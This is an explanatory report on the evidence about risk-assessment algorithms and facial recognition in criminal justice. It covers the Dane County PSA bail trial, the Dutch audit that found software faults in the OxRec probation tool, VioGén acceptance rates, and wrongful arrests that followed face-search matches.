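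Each hearing typically took three to seven minutes, and a commissioner saw about 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. With or without the PSA report, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The prosecutor often described the person's criminal record, and a public defender might mention a job or family in the county. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily ordered one. The trial therefore tested what the score added to a hearing that already covered some of the same facts.

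### How often the commissioner agreed with the score

The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the following counts.

| Recommendation and decision | Report withheld (943 cases) | Report shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and ordered | 510 | 543 |
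| Signature bond recommended, cash bail ordered | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond ordered | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail recommended and ordered | 149 | 173 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 75.5% of the time, according to the counts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this figure as 70%, but that is the rate at which commissioners agreed with recommendations they had not seen. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and showing the report produced a net increase in agreement of about one decision in 18. The Spanish police's acceptance rate may also include decisions that officers would have made without the algorithm.

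The report made the most difference when it recommended cash. Commissioners ordered cash in 52% of these cases when they saw the recommendation and 43% when they did not. They also agreed slightly more often with recommendations for a signature bond when they saw them, so the changes cancelled out, and about three-quarters of people received a signature bond whether or not commissioners saw the report. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the report made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found little effect on racial differences.

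### Counting errors that nobody can observe

Whether decisions improved depends on two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who then misses court or commits a new offence, and demanding cash needlessly. Only the first appears in the records, again because of selective labels.

Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in this hidden error. Let *q* be the share of people who would stay out of trouble if they received a signature bond. Chance divided the cases, so *q* is the same in both groups apart from sampling error. Every such person either receives a signature bond, which is a correct release, or has to post cash needlessly:

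*q* = correct releases + needless bail

The total is the same in both groups, so if one part grows, the other must shrink by the same amount:

needless bail (shown) − needless bail (withheld) = correct releases (withheld) − correct releases (shown)

Court records contain both quantities on the right. If correct releases fall by three percentage points when commissioners see the report, needless bail must have risen by three points. The method cannot reveal how common needless bail is in either group, only the difference between them. (A line in the journal version that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues published in 2025 under the same title has the sign reversed, but the theorem after it is correct.)

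In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, 494 of the 943 people in the group without the report (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new offence, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) in the group with the report. With new crime as the outcome, correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so needless bail fell by the same amount. The same calculation gives the changes for all three outcomes, in percentage points of all cases.

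| Change when the commissioner saw the report | Missed court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong releases | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Correct releases | −0.6 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| Needless bail | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| All errors (wrong releases plus needless bail, before rounding) | +0.8 | −1.7 | +2.0 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for people's characteristics and criminal records and also found no significant change in either kind of error. They found the same when they analysed men, women, white people and non-white people separately.

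But the trial does not rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for all errors on new crime, using the simple arithmetic above, runs from about nine points fewer to about five and a half points more. A change of five points in either direction would matter to a county.

The argument also assumes that the report affected people's behaviour only through the bail decision, which may not have fully held in Dane County. Greiner and colleagues describe that when a commissioner referred someone to pretrial services without naming a level of supervision, staff used the level printed on the report if there was one and otherwise used their own judgement. Two people with the same bond might therefore have been supervised differently, and supervision can affect whether someone comes to court.

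### The recommendation without the commissioner

Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined what would have happened if commissioners had always followed the PSA's recommendation. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases, whereas commissioners ordered it in about 25%.

No one in the trial received an automatic decision, so the tool's performance on its own can only be estimated as a range. In the group without the report, 195 people received a signature bond when the tool would have required cash, and the records show how they behaved. Another 89 had to post cash when the tool would have released them, and how they would have behaved if released without it is unknown. The researchers calculated the best and worst cases for the tool, in effect by varying how many of these 89 would have got into trouble, and used information from both groups to narrow the range. Even in the best case,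 the tool alone would have required cash unnecessarily in significantly more cases than the commissioners did, especially for non-white people. Most differences in wrong releases were not significant.

Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how much harm each error does. For missed hearings, the commissioners' unaided decisions were clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For new violent crime, they were clearly better if it is at least 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

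These results are weaker evidence of how well the formula ranks people than they appear to be. The recommendation came from a local matrix, and a higher threshold for cash bail would have changed the balance of errors without changing the scores. The result for violent crime is also partly due to the low rate of reoffending, because only about 6% of people committed a new violent offence and almost any rule that requires cash bail more often will make more mistakes by that measure. In the New York simulations, by contrast, the researchers could compare the model with judges who detained the same number of people.

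The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3, a language model that was given the PSA's inputs and told to decide as a Dane County judge would. It also needlessly required cash bail more often than the commissioners did. This is weak evidence about current language models because they are far more capable than Llama 3 and the experiment used only one set of instructions.

A further analysis examined when commissioners should see the recommendation. With new crime as the outcome, showing the recommendation was worthwhile only when the two main scores were relatively high and the violence flag was present. Showing it in those cases alone would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

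### The final results

The analyses described so far used interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, with all 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. Seeing the report moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with an arrest score of 5, the score Paul received in New Orleans, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the report, compared with 58% when they did not. Most of this difference came from commissioners who saw the report setting cash bail of $500 or less instead.

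These changes had no visible effect on later outcomes. New crime occurred in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. Danser and colleagues found no significant difference in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

They suggest two explanations, which they call their best guesses. First, the PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave under a lenient bail decision but not under a stricter one. If so, even perfect advice about bail could hardly have reduced crime or missed hearings. It could still have kept more people out of jail, but the number of days in jail did not change either.

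One apparent benefit in Greiner and colleagues' interim data was that the type and amount of bail varied much less among cases with the report. People with similar records may therefore have received more similar treatment, which is fairer if the advice is sound.

Dane County went ahead with the PSA before these results were available. In a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for eligible people in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final report, the kind of evidence Green wants before adoption, is dated four years later.

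### One county and very few judges

The trial's most serious limitation is that very few people made the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues say it compares a judge who has the PSA with "the same human judge" without it, while the final report refers to commissioners in the plural. Either way, the 1,891 cases provide good evidence about the people who decided them but very little about judges in general.

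Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A risk score that changed nothing for one of these magistrates might therefore have changed a great deal for another. An average across the judges Angelova and her co-authors studied would likewise have hidden the few who used their discretion well.

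The same commissioners decided cases with and without a PSA report, so they might have learned from the reports and applied the lesson to cases without one, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done. That would have made the PSA's effect look smaller than it was. Imai and colleagues found no sign that the assignment of earlier cases affected later decisions, but their test could easily miss a habit that developed slowly.

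Local conditions also limit what the trial can show. From April 2017, Dane County let people sign up for text-message reminders of their hearings, and in May 2018 it made the reminders mandatory for those under pretrial monitoring. Reminders were available whether or not the commissioner saw a report, so they do not bias the comparison. But they may have reduced missed hearings, leaving fewer for better bail decisions to prevent.

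The trial measured whether a score improves a commissioner's decisions. It did not test whether commissioners notice when a score is wrong, which matters most for laws on human review. Testing this would have required giving them some reports with known errors, which would be hard to justify when people's liberty is at stake.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

Other studies suggest larger effects, but their designs are weaker. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of agencies that adopted risk tools. They found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, where a value below 1 means that the outcome was less common with the tool. If both rates had been 30% before, incarceration would fall to about 21% and reoffending to about 27%.

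Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small, though a fall in incarceration from 30% to 21% would be a success for most reforms. The larger problem is that the tools may not have caused the fall. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

Such bias could have arisen in Dane County. Ten months before it introduced the PSA, the county adopted a rule that brought people to their first hearing sooner. Greiner and colleagues report that the median time from booking to that hearing fell from 64.5 hours under the old rule to 47.7 hours under the new one. A study that compared jail time in 2015 and 2018 could have credited the PSA with a reduction that came from the new rule. Counties often adopt risk tools alongside other reforms, so before-and-after studies will tend to make the tools look better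 than they are.

Lawson and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently. They also reported a shortage of good studies, so this finding is not strong enough to set aside what Albright found in Kentucky.

### How to read frequent overrides

Researchers broadly agree that American judges often override risk tools, but they draw different lessons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges treat the tools as a substitute for thinking. They point out that the scores' influence in Virginia declined over time, whereas one might expect automation bias to grow as judges got used to the tool. They think this should reassure lawyers who fear that judges will simply follow the scores.

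Overrides are evidence against the claim that judges defer blindly, but they help only if they occur in the right cases. Most of the judges Angelova and her co-authors studied got worse results by overriding the algorithm. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed recommendations for cash bail and for signature bonds separately, and found no evidence that the report made commissioners better at identifying which recommendations to reject. A judge can also defer too little in some cases and too much in others, and an overall override rate would not reveal either problem.

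The Dane County commissioners nonetheless made fewer needless demands for cash bail than the tool would have made alone, while most of the judges studied by Angelova and her co-authors did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Part of the contrast may come from how the studies measure success. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that Angelova and her co-authors considered misconduct among the people judges released. The Dane County analysis also counts needless bail as an error, so commissioners do better on its measure when they are lenient towards people who would have behaved well. The tools and judges also differed.

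Some departures from a formula have a good explanation that is missing from the data. Manchanda and colleagues modelled each Harris County magistrate's decisions with simple rules and identified the decisions that no good model could explain, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. They read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions. Every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county that the dataset lacked, or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. Paul's jail record from another state is that kind of fact. The study did not examine whether these decisions turned out better or test the effect of giving magistrates a score.

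Judges also depart from risk scores for reasons that have less to do with the defendant. In Dane County, circuit judges could consult the PSA report when they later reviewed someone's bail, but Greiner and colleagues found that few did. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how the tool calculated it.

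## Audits of systems in use

Auditors who can inspect a tool's software can find calculation errors that people who cannot see how it calculates scores are unlikely to notice. Between January and October 2025, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice inspectorate, conducted its first investigation of algorithms. Inspectors read the source code of OxRec, the Dutch probation services' risk tool, and traced its version history back to 2018. They concluded that the services had never applied the formula correctly. In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

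### From thirteen answers to a risk category

A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about a suspect or convicted person, covering sex, age, length of detention, current and earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol and drug misuse, and mental health problems. Each answer has a weight, and the software adds up the weights. In the formula for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

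Researchers at Oxford University estimated these weights with Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for studying how long patients survive. In its standard form, the chance of reoffending within a given period is

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(total)

Here *S* is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend during the period. Adding a weight *w* to someone's total multiplies their underlying rate of reoffending by exp(*w*).

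OxRec estimates the percentage risk of any new offence and of a violent one, each over one year and two years. The two-year figure determines the risk category, according to the thresholds in *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public online Algorithm Register. For any offence, "medium" starts at 30% and "high" at 50%. For a violent offence, "medium" starts at 10% and "high" at 30%.

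### Three faults in the software

OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The Dutch software swapped the two formulas, so it overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for people who had.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This mistake alone would have made it apply the wrong formula to them, but the swap cancelled it out, so the software applied the right one.

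That coincidence complicates the repair. In the government's response to the audit, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary for justice wrote that the services had corrected the swap in autumn 2025. The response mentions a few adjustments but specifies only this one. If programmers corrected the swap but left the six-month rule unchanged, people with short detentions began to get the wrong formula that autumn.

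The remaining fault was that the software used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse when predicting general reoffending, instead of the 0.571 the developers had published. Under the standard Cox formula, drug misuse should multiply the rate of reoffending by 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67. Correcting this fault alone would raise an estimate of 35% to about 37%, which is still "medium".

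### How often the category was wrong

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the developers' formula and once as the probation services had applied it. The second calculation included the software faults and left out two factors that the services do not use, migration background and severe mental illness.

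| Risk category in the services' version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the developers' version | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the services' version underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points in either direction. Errors for violent reoffending were much smaller, mostly around one point, because the two swapped formulas differ less for violent offences.

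These percentages were calculated from a list of combinations, which may differ considerably from the people officers assessed. In a full list, every yes-or-no factor is "yes" half the time, so half of the imaginary people would have a severe mental illness such as psychosis. The list also gives a prison term of two years or more the same weight as a short one. Both features probably make underestimates look more common than they were. Probation officers also advise on suspects and on people who have never been detained, and for these groups the swap raised the score.

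The developers' version includes migration background, which the Dutch services removed because using it would distinguish directly between people by ethnicity, in conflict with the constitution. Part of the 21% therefore comes from leaving out a variable that no Dutch probation service could lawfully use. The developers' version also gives only a prediction, so a category that matches it may still be wrong about the person.

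Much of this caution disappeared when the findings reached the public. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), put the error at about a quarter of recommendations, although the simulation gave 21% and involved no real recommendations. A member of parliament then cited the figure of a quarter in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) and asked how many perpetrators of serious violence had been released early because of the errors, although the category for violence changed in only about 6% of combinations.

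### A Swedish formula for Dutch suspects

Even if the program had contained no errors, it would have used data that did not fit the people it assessed. The Oxford researchers estimated the weights from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some time between 2001 and 2009. Dutch officers apply those weights to prisoners, to convicted people who were never detained, and to suspects who have not been convicted.

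Before the services adopted OxRec, its developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It ranked them less well than it had ranked the Swedes, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75, and it greatly overestimated their risk. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences, yet reoffended less. The developers then multiplied everyone's prediction by the same number so that the average matched the Dutch reoffending rate. This left the ranking unchanged, and each risk factor kept its Swedish weight even if it mattered less in the Netherlands.

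The Dutch also defined 11 of the 13 factors differently. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, volunteering and caring for one's children also count. A Dutch father at home with his children therefore gets the weight derived from Swedes with paid jobs, although nobody had checked that the two situations lower the risk equally. The researchers who ran the Dutch test thought such differences might partly explain the weaker result.

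The two missing factors caused a different kind of error. To remove migration background, the developers gave every person 30.75% of its weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. This is a reasonable way to estimate a group's average risk, but it treats each person as about one-third migrant, when in fact a person either has a migration background or does not. The adjustment does not change anyone's rank, since everyone gets the same addition.

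The lack of data on severe mental illness is a more serious problem in practice. The Dutch test data did not record it, so the software scores everyone as if they did not have it and gives officers no way to enter it. A man with psychosis therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical man without it, although severe mental illness was associated with a higher risk in the Swedish data. Officers often know about a diagnosis and could adjust for it themselves, but only if someone has told them that the score leaves it out.

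Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid argues that the services should have retrained the model by re-estimating all the weights from Dutch data. The weights depend on one another, so removing one factor affects the rest. The services could have retrained it before adopting the tool, or later with the data they had collected since 2018.

However, retraining the model without migration background could worsen another problem, because the new model may give more weight to associated factors such as neighbourhood. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The services and the responsible minister answered that OxRec had no question about ethnicity, which does not address his objection. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them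 only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions.

The services never tested whether the neighbourhood score substantially improved predictions. They estimated its average effect at 0 to 2% and offered this as reassurance. The inspectors used the same figure to argue that a factor that barely changed the predictions could hardly improve them substantially.

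### Why officers and courts did not notice

OxRec is officially meant to support an officer's judgement, not replace it. The officer interviews the person, collects information on matters such as housing, work and attitude, and fills in OxRec last. The officer may depart from the result but must give reasons.

An internal training podcast told staff to take OxRec seriously and described their own unaided judgement as no more reliable than tossing a coin. It also said that an officer who thinks the risk is medium when OxRec rates it as low could check whether the percentage was only one or two points short of medium, and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the average error for general reoffending was more than twice that gap.

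The software added to the pressure by asking for the officer's final judgement immediately after displaying the OxRec result, and by copying the percentage and category into the report automatically. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. They interviewed only five officers, but some of them said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it meant less thinking and less explaining, and that it could settle doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score.

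In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78% of cases. The inspectors say this figure cannot show what officers would have concluded without the tool. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam came closer to measuring influence. It found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record influenced the final judgement most, and that the score was the most important factor for violence. That study is also limited, because an officer and a formula that use the same facts will tend to reach similar results even if neither influences the other.

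The software faults were hard for officers to see. The officers could not see the weights, so they could not tell which answers had produced a high score. They often did not learn whether a person reoffended. Many of the errors were also too small to seem odd, since an experienced officer has no reason to doubt 34% when the formula should have given 39%.

Judges were even further removed from the calculation, because they received the percentage in a report by a professional who had apparently considered it. The inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings and did not search unpublished ones. The developers had published the formula, so anyone with a person's 13 answers could in principle have recalculated the score. Publishing the formula helps only if someone does this, and officers, lawyers and judges each had reason to assume that someone else had.

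That should have been the services' job, but no person or committee was responsible for the algorithms. The services had too few software tests to find the faults, and they did not revalidate the tool after 2018. A programmer could have found the swap by scoring a few invented cases with the published formula and comparing the results with the software's.

The services' other tools can mislead a reviewer even when the software works correctly. Officers assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences with up to three instruments, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. The inspectors found no faults in the code, and officers can see how many points each answer adds. But the tools show the result only as a category, without a percentage. "High" on STATIC-99R starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, which would count as "low" for general reoffending on OxRec. The manuals also require officers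 who use more than one instrument to combine the results, which the software doesn't do for them. Final judgements matched these tools in 82.1% of cases.

### The pause and the government's answers

The inspectors gave their first findings to the boards of the three probation organisations in July 2025. The services paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 further assessments in those seven months, although some came after the swap was fixed.

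When asked in parliament why this had taken so long, the new state secretary, Van Bruggen, replied that many officers relied on OxRec in their daily work and that the services needed time to prepare new working arrangements (Struijs and Van Bruggen). The inspectors had considered it logical to suspend the tool if the services could not repair it quickly, but they had not studied how suspension would affect the work.

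During the pause, officers continue to estimate the risk of reoffending from their structured interviews and files, and a second officer or a group of colleagues checks the result. The services now depend on officers' judgement, which their podcast had compared, probably unfairly, to a coin toss. Neither the audit nor the government's response tested whether advice is better or worse without OxRec. Even with an AUC of 0.68 and faulty software, the tool may still have provided useful information.

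The inspectors did not examine whether the faults changed anyone's treatment. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, nobody can establish this afterwards, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary answered that there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably been punished too heavily because of an algorithm's estimate.

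The government's reason for not tracing the effects of wrong scores is human review, which was supposed to protect people from them. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because no one had searched the case files. The government is right that officers cannot now say what they would have written in 2021 had they seen a different score, but recalculating the scores is much easier than reconstructing the advice. If the services still have the answers that officers entered, they could run them through the correct formula and count how many people were placed in the wrong category. This would replace the simulated 21% with an actual figure and identify the files with the largest errors.

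Neighbourhood and income are statistically associated with reoffending, and the state secretary agreed that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic. The services will remove them only if further research shows that they lead to unjustified distinctions between people.

The government wants to bring OxRec back after the improvements and expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026. The Algorithm Register entry, dated 16 February 2026, lists the tool as "in development" and notes that the services are repeating the Dutch validation. It also states that there is "always meaningful human intervention", which the inspectors had just questioned.

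### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

The probation services did nothing to prepare for the AI Act because they believed it did not cover OxRec, arguing that the tool does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors replied that a system does not have to keep learning to count as AI under the Act. In their view, OxRec is AI because a computer derived its weights from examples with known outcomes, and as an existing system it must meet most of the high-risk duties from August 2030.

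The inspectors reason that OxRec at first sight falls under the ban on crime prediction, since it predicts offending by profiling people, but that it escapes the ban because the officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. The tool's lawfulness therefore depends on the officer's contribution, and the inspectors found that the training and the software put that contribution under pressure.

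Bijlsma and colleagues agree that continuous learning is not decisive, but they think the inspectors are too certain about the rest. The Act requires that a system "infers" how to produce its output, and the dispute is about what counts as inferring. With Cox regression, a researcher decides which factors to include and how they combine, and the computer only calculates the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, such as a distinct risk group of young suspects with many convictions. On a strict reading of "infers", only the neural network meets the requirement.

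A good argument against that reading is that computer scientists routinely use the term machine learning for methods as simple as Cox regression, including one common in spam filters. Whether people call a method statistics or machine learning depends partly on their discipline and on whether they want to explain something or predict it. OxRec's purpose is to predict, and predictions are among the outputs the Act names.

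The inspectors' treatment of the other three tools is harder to defend. They classed them as outside the Act because people devised the scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues object that this exception seems to be meant for software that follows simple instructions, such as sorting a customer list, and that the scores of these tools also come from statistical research. (An officer who fills in such a tool on paper would not be using a machine-based system at all.)

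A broad definition of AI could extend the AI Act to statistical methods in general, with consequences for schools, banks and hospitals that legislators probably did not intend, while a narrow one would leave out formulas that affect people's liberty in a field that the Act treats as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice to the EU's Court of Justice. The classification made no difference to the harm to people whom OxRec scored, since a swapped formula is equally wrong under either definition. Data protection law also applied to the services regardless of their view of the AI Act. The inspectors found that the services had never carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for profiling on any of the four tools.

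### What acceptance rates reveal about VioGén

Neither the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for partner violence, nor OxRec's 78% measures deference, so the difference between them is not evidence that Spanish officers defer more than Dutch ones. The VioGén figure is also more than a decade old.

Suppose VioGén assigns the right risk level in 950 of 1,000 cases. Officers who correct all 50 errors and change nothing else accept 95% of the scores. Officers who change 50 scores at random also accept 95%, but on average they change only two or three of the wrong scores and 47 or 48 of the right ones. The acceptance rate is therefore the same whether review corrects every error or makes the scores less accurate overall.

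To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to know which scores were wrong, or at least what officers thought before they saw the scores. The Dutch procedure nearly provides the second kind of evidence, because officers complete their own investigation before they fill in OxRec. If they also had to record a risk level in the software at that point, the services could see how often the score changed an officer's mind and in which direction. An auditor could also test officers, without endangering anyone, by giving them practice files with planted errors.

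Spanish officers can raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so they cannot correct a score that is too high. The unnecessary protection then takes police time away from women in greater danger. Officers also need a reason to raise the level. If the woman has not mentioned a threat, or none of the questions brings it up, the officer knows no more about it than the software has recorded.

A risk tool can rank danger well and still give a low or medium rating to most of the women who are later killed. Suppose the police rate 100,000 women as low or medium risk and 1,000 as high or extreme, and partners later kill 20 women in the first group and five in the second. Four in five of the victims had a low or medium rating, yet the risk of death was 25 times as high for women rated high or extreme. The BBC reported the case of Lina, whom VioGén had placed at medium risk before she was killed.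 Her death shows that the protection she had was not enough, but it is harder to establish whether the formula was also at fault.

Police protection also makes VioGén harder to audit, because it can prevent the attacks that the system predicts. A fair audit would have to compare later violence at each risk level and account for the protection each woman received.

An audit would also have to compare the running software with the formula its designers intended, as did the check that exposed the fault in OxRec. A review of outcome data alone could easily miss such a fault, because killings are rare and a tool with a wrong weight may still rank most cases sensibly. But for an individual woman, a difference of one risk level can determine how soon the police contact her again.

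## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

A wrong face match is easier to prove than a wrong risk score because a bank statement, for example, may show that the suspect was in another state. The known wrongful arrests therefore show in some detail how officers check an algorithm's output.

### How a search finds a lookalike

A facial recognition search compares the police's picture, called the probe image, with a database and returns a list of the most similar faces, ranked by similarity score. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) explained in a letter to a Maryland police chief that the list sometimes contains hundreds of candidates. At most one candidate is the suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the top one may still look very much like the suspect.

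A larger database makes a convincing wrong match more likely. Suppose a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of looking enough like the probe image to convince a detective. Among *N* strangers, the expected number of such lookalikes is *N* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Strangers in the database | Expected lookalikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
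| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

Police want a larger database because it is also more likely to contain the real offender. But a detective who searches ten million faces must tell the offender from about ten other people who resemble the suspect image just as closely. Sottile reports in CNN's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Clearview AI, an American company, searches billions of photographs from websites and social media.

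The chance *p* varies from person to person. The ACLU letter cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which false positive rates were up to 100 times as high for Asian and Black people. Multiplying *p* by 100 raises the expected number of lookalikes as much as searching a database 100 times as large. Blur, shadow and an awkward camera angle also make errors more likely.

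Police rules commonly treat a facial recognition match as a lead that officers must check before arresting anyone. Clearview requires its customers to accept that results are "indicative and not definitive" (Biometric Update, *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*). Such rules usually don't specify what counts as a check.

### Four arrests

The shortest of four well-documented detentions took place in England. Thames Valley Police had a CCTV still of a burglar in Milton Keynes, and a search of the Police National Database returned Alvi Choudhury, who lived more than 100 miles away in Southampton, as a possible match. He had no convictions, and his photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once, more than four years before the burglary. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley Police's request. He spent almost ten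 hours in custody, until the officers who came to interview him saw his face and quickly agreed that he was not the man in the still.

This account comes from his solicitor, Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Gould is suing both forces for him, and notes that English police guidance treats matches as "investigative leads only". Gould also cites a December 2025 government report in which the database's search tool had a false positive rate of 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. The association of police and crime commissioners responded that nobody was known to have suffered from this bias, "more by luck than design".

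Detroit police held Robert Williams for thirty hours in January 2020. Facial recognition software had flagged his driving-licence photograph as a likely match for a man on a watch shop's security video, according to Newsday (2024). Police then put the photograph in a line-up of six, and a witness picked it. Officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* quotes the ACLU describing the case as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of this kind.

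It is unclear which rules those officers were following. Detroit police told Michigan Public that only general policies applied at the time of the arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). But ACLU of Maryland quotes a Detroit directive, in force from 19 September 2019, which stated in capital letters that a match was not a positive identification. The ACLU complained in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy when police ran the search. If the search came before the directive and the arrest after it, the directive did not prevent the arrest.

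Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent 163 days in jail. In spring 2025 someone used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview, which returned Lipps as a possible match, and West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo police. A Fargo detective then compared the security video with her social media and licence photographs. The dates in the table come mainly from the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026).

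| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Fargo police send their investigation to the prosecutor |
| 1 July | The prosecutor issues charges and a judge signs a warrant |
| 14 July | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | Lipps arrives at the jail in Fargo |
| 5 December | The detective learns that she is in custody, according to Fargo police |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells the prosecutor about evidence in her favour |
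| 19 December | The detective interviews her |
| 23 December | Police, prosecutor and judge agree to drop the charges |
| 24 December | Lipps leaves jail |

According to the police timeline, she left jail on 23 December, but a police statement in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* gives the following day, as do most other accounts. The reason for her long detention in Tennessee is also disputed. Fargo police told FOX 29 that Tennessee officers had arrested her for a probation violation. According to the summary of her own complaint in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Tennessee did hold her while it resolved alleged violations in an unrelated matter. But her lawyers told CNN that they had seen a 14 July email informing North Dakota officials of her arrest.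 The probation matter does not explain her 55 days in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

Police knew that Lipps lived in Tennessee, and her bank records showed purchases there at the time of the fraud. The case ended 11 days after her lawyer told the prosecutor about this evidence. According to her complaint, she also differed from the woman in the video in build, facial features and tattoos.

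Fargo's detectives also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the security footage as well as the ID. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reported that Dave Zibolski, the police chief at the time, discovered the error in March 2026 and pointed out that the photograph on a fake ID need not show the person carrying it. Even a correct match could therefore have led police to the wrong woman.

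Kimberlee Williams's case began in December 2019, when someone impersonated a customer at a bank branch in Montgomery County, Maryland. The bank's investigator sent a security image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. According to Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Police never learned who had run the search or with what software.

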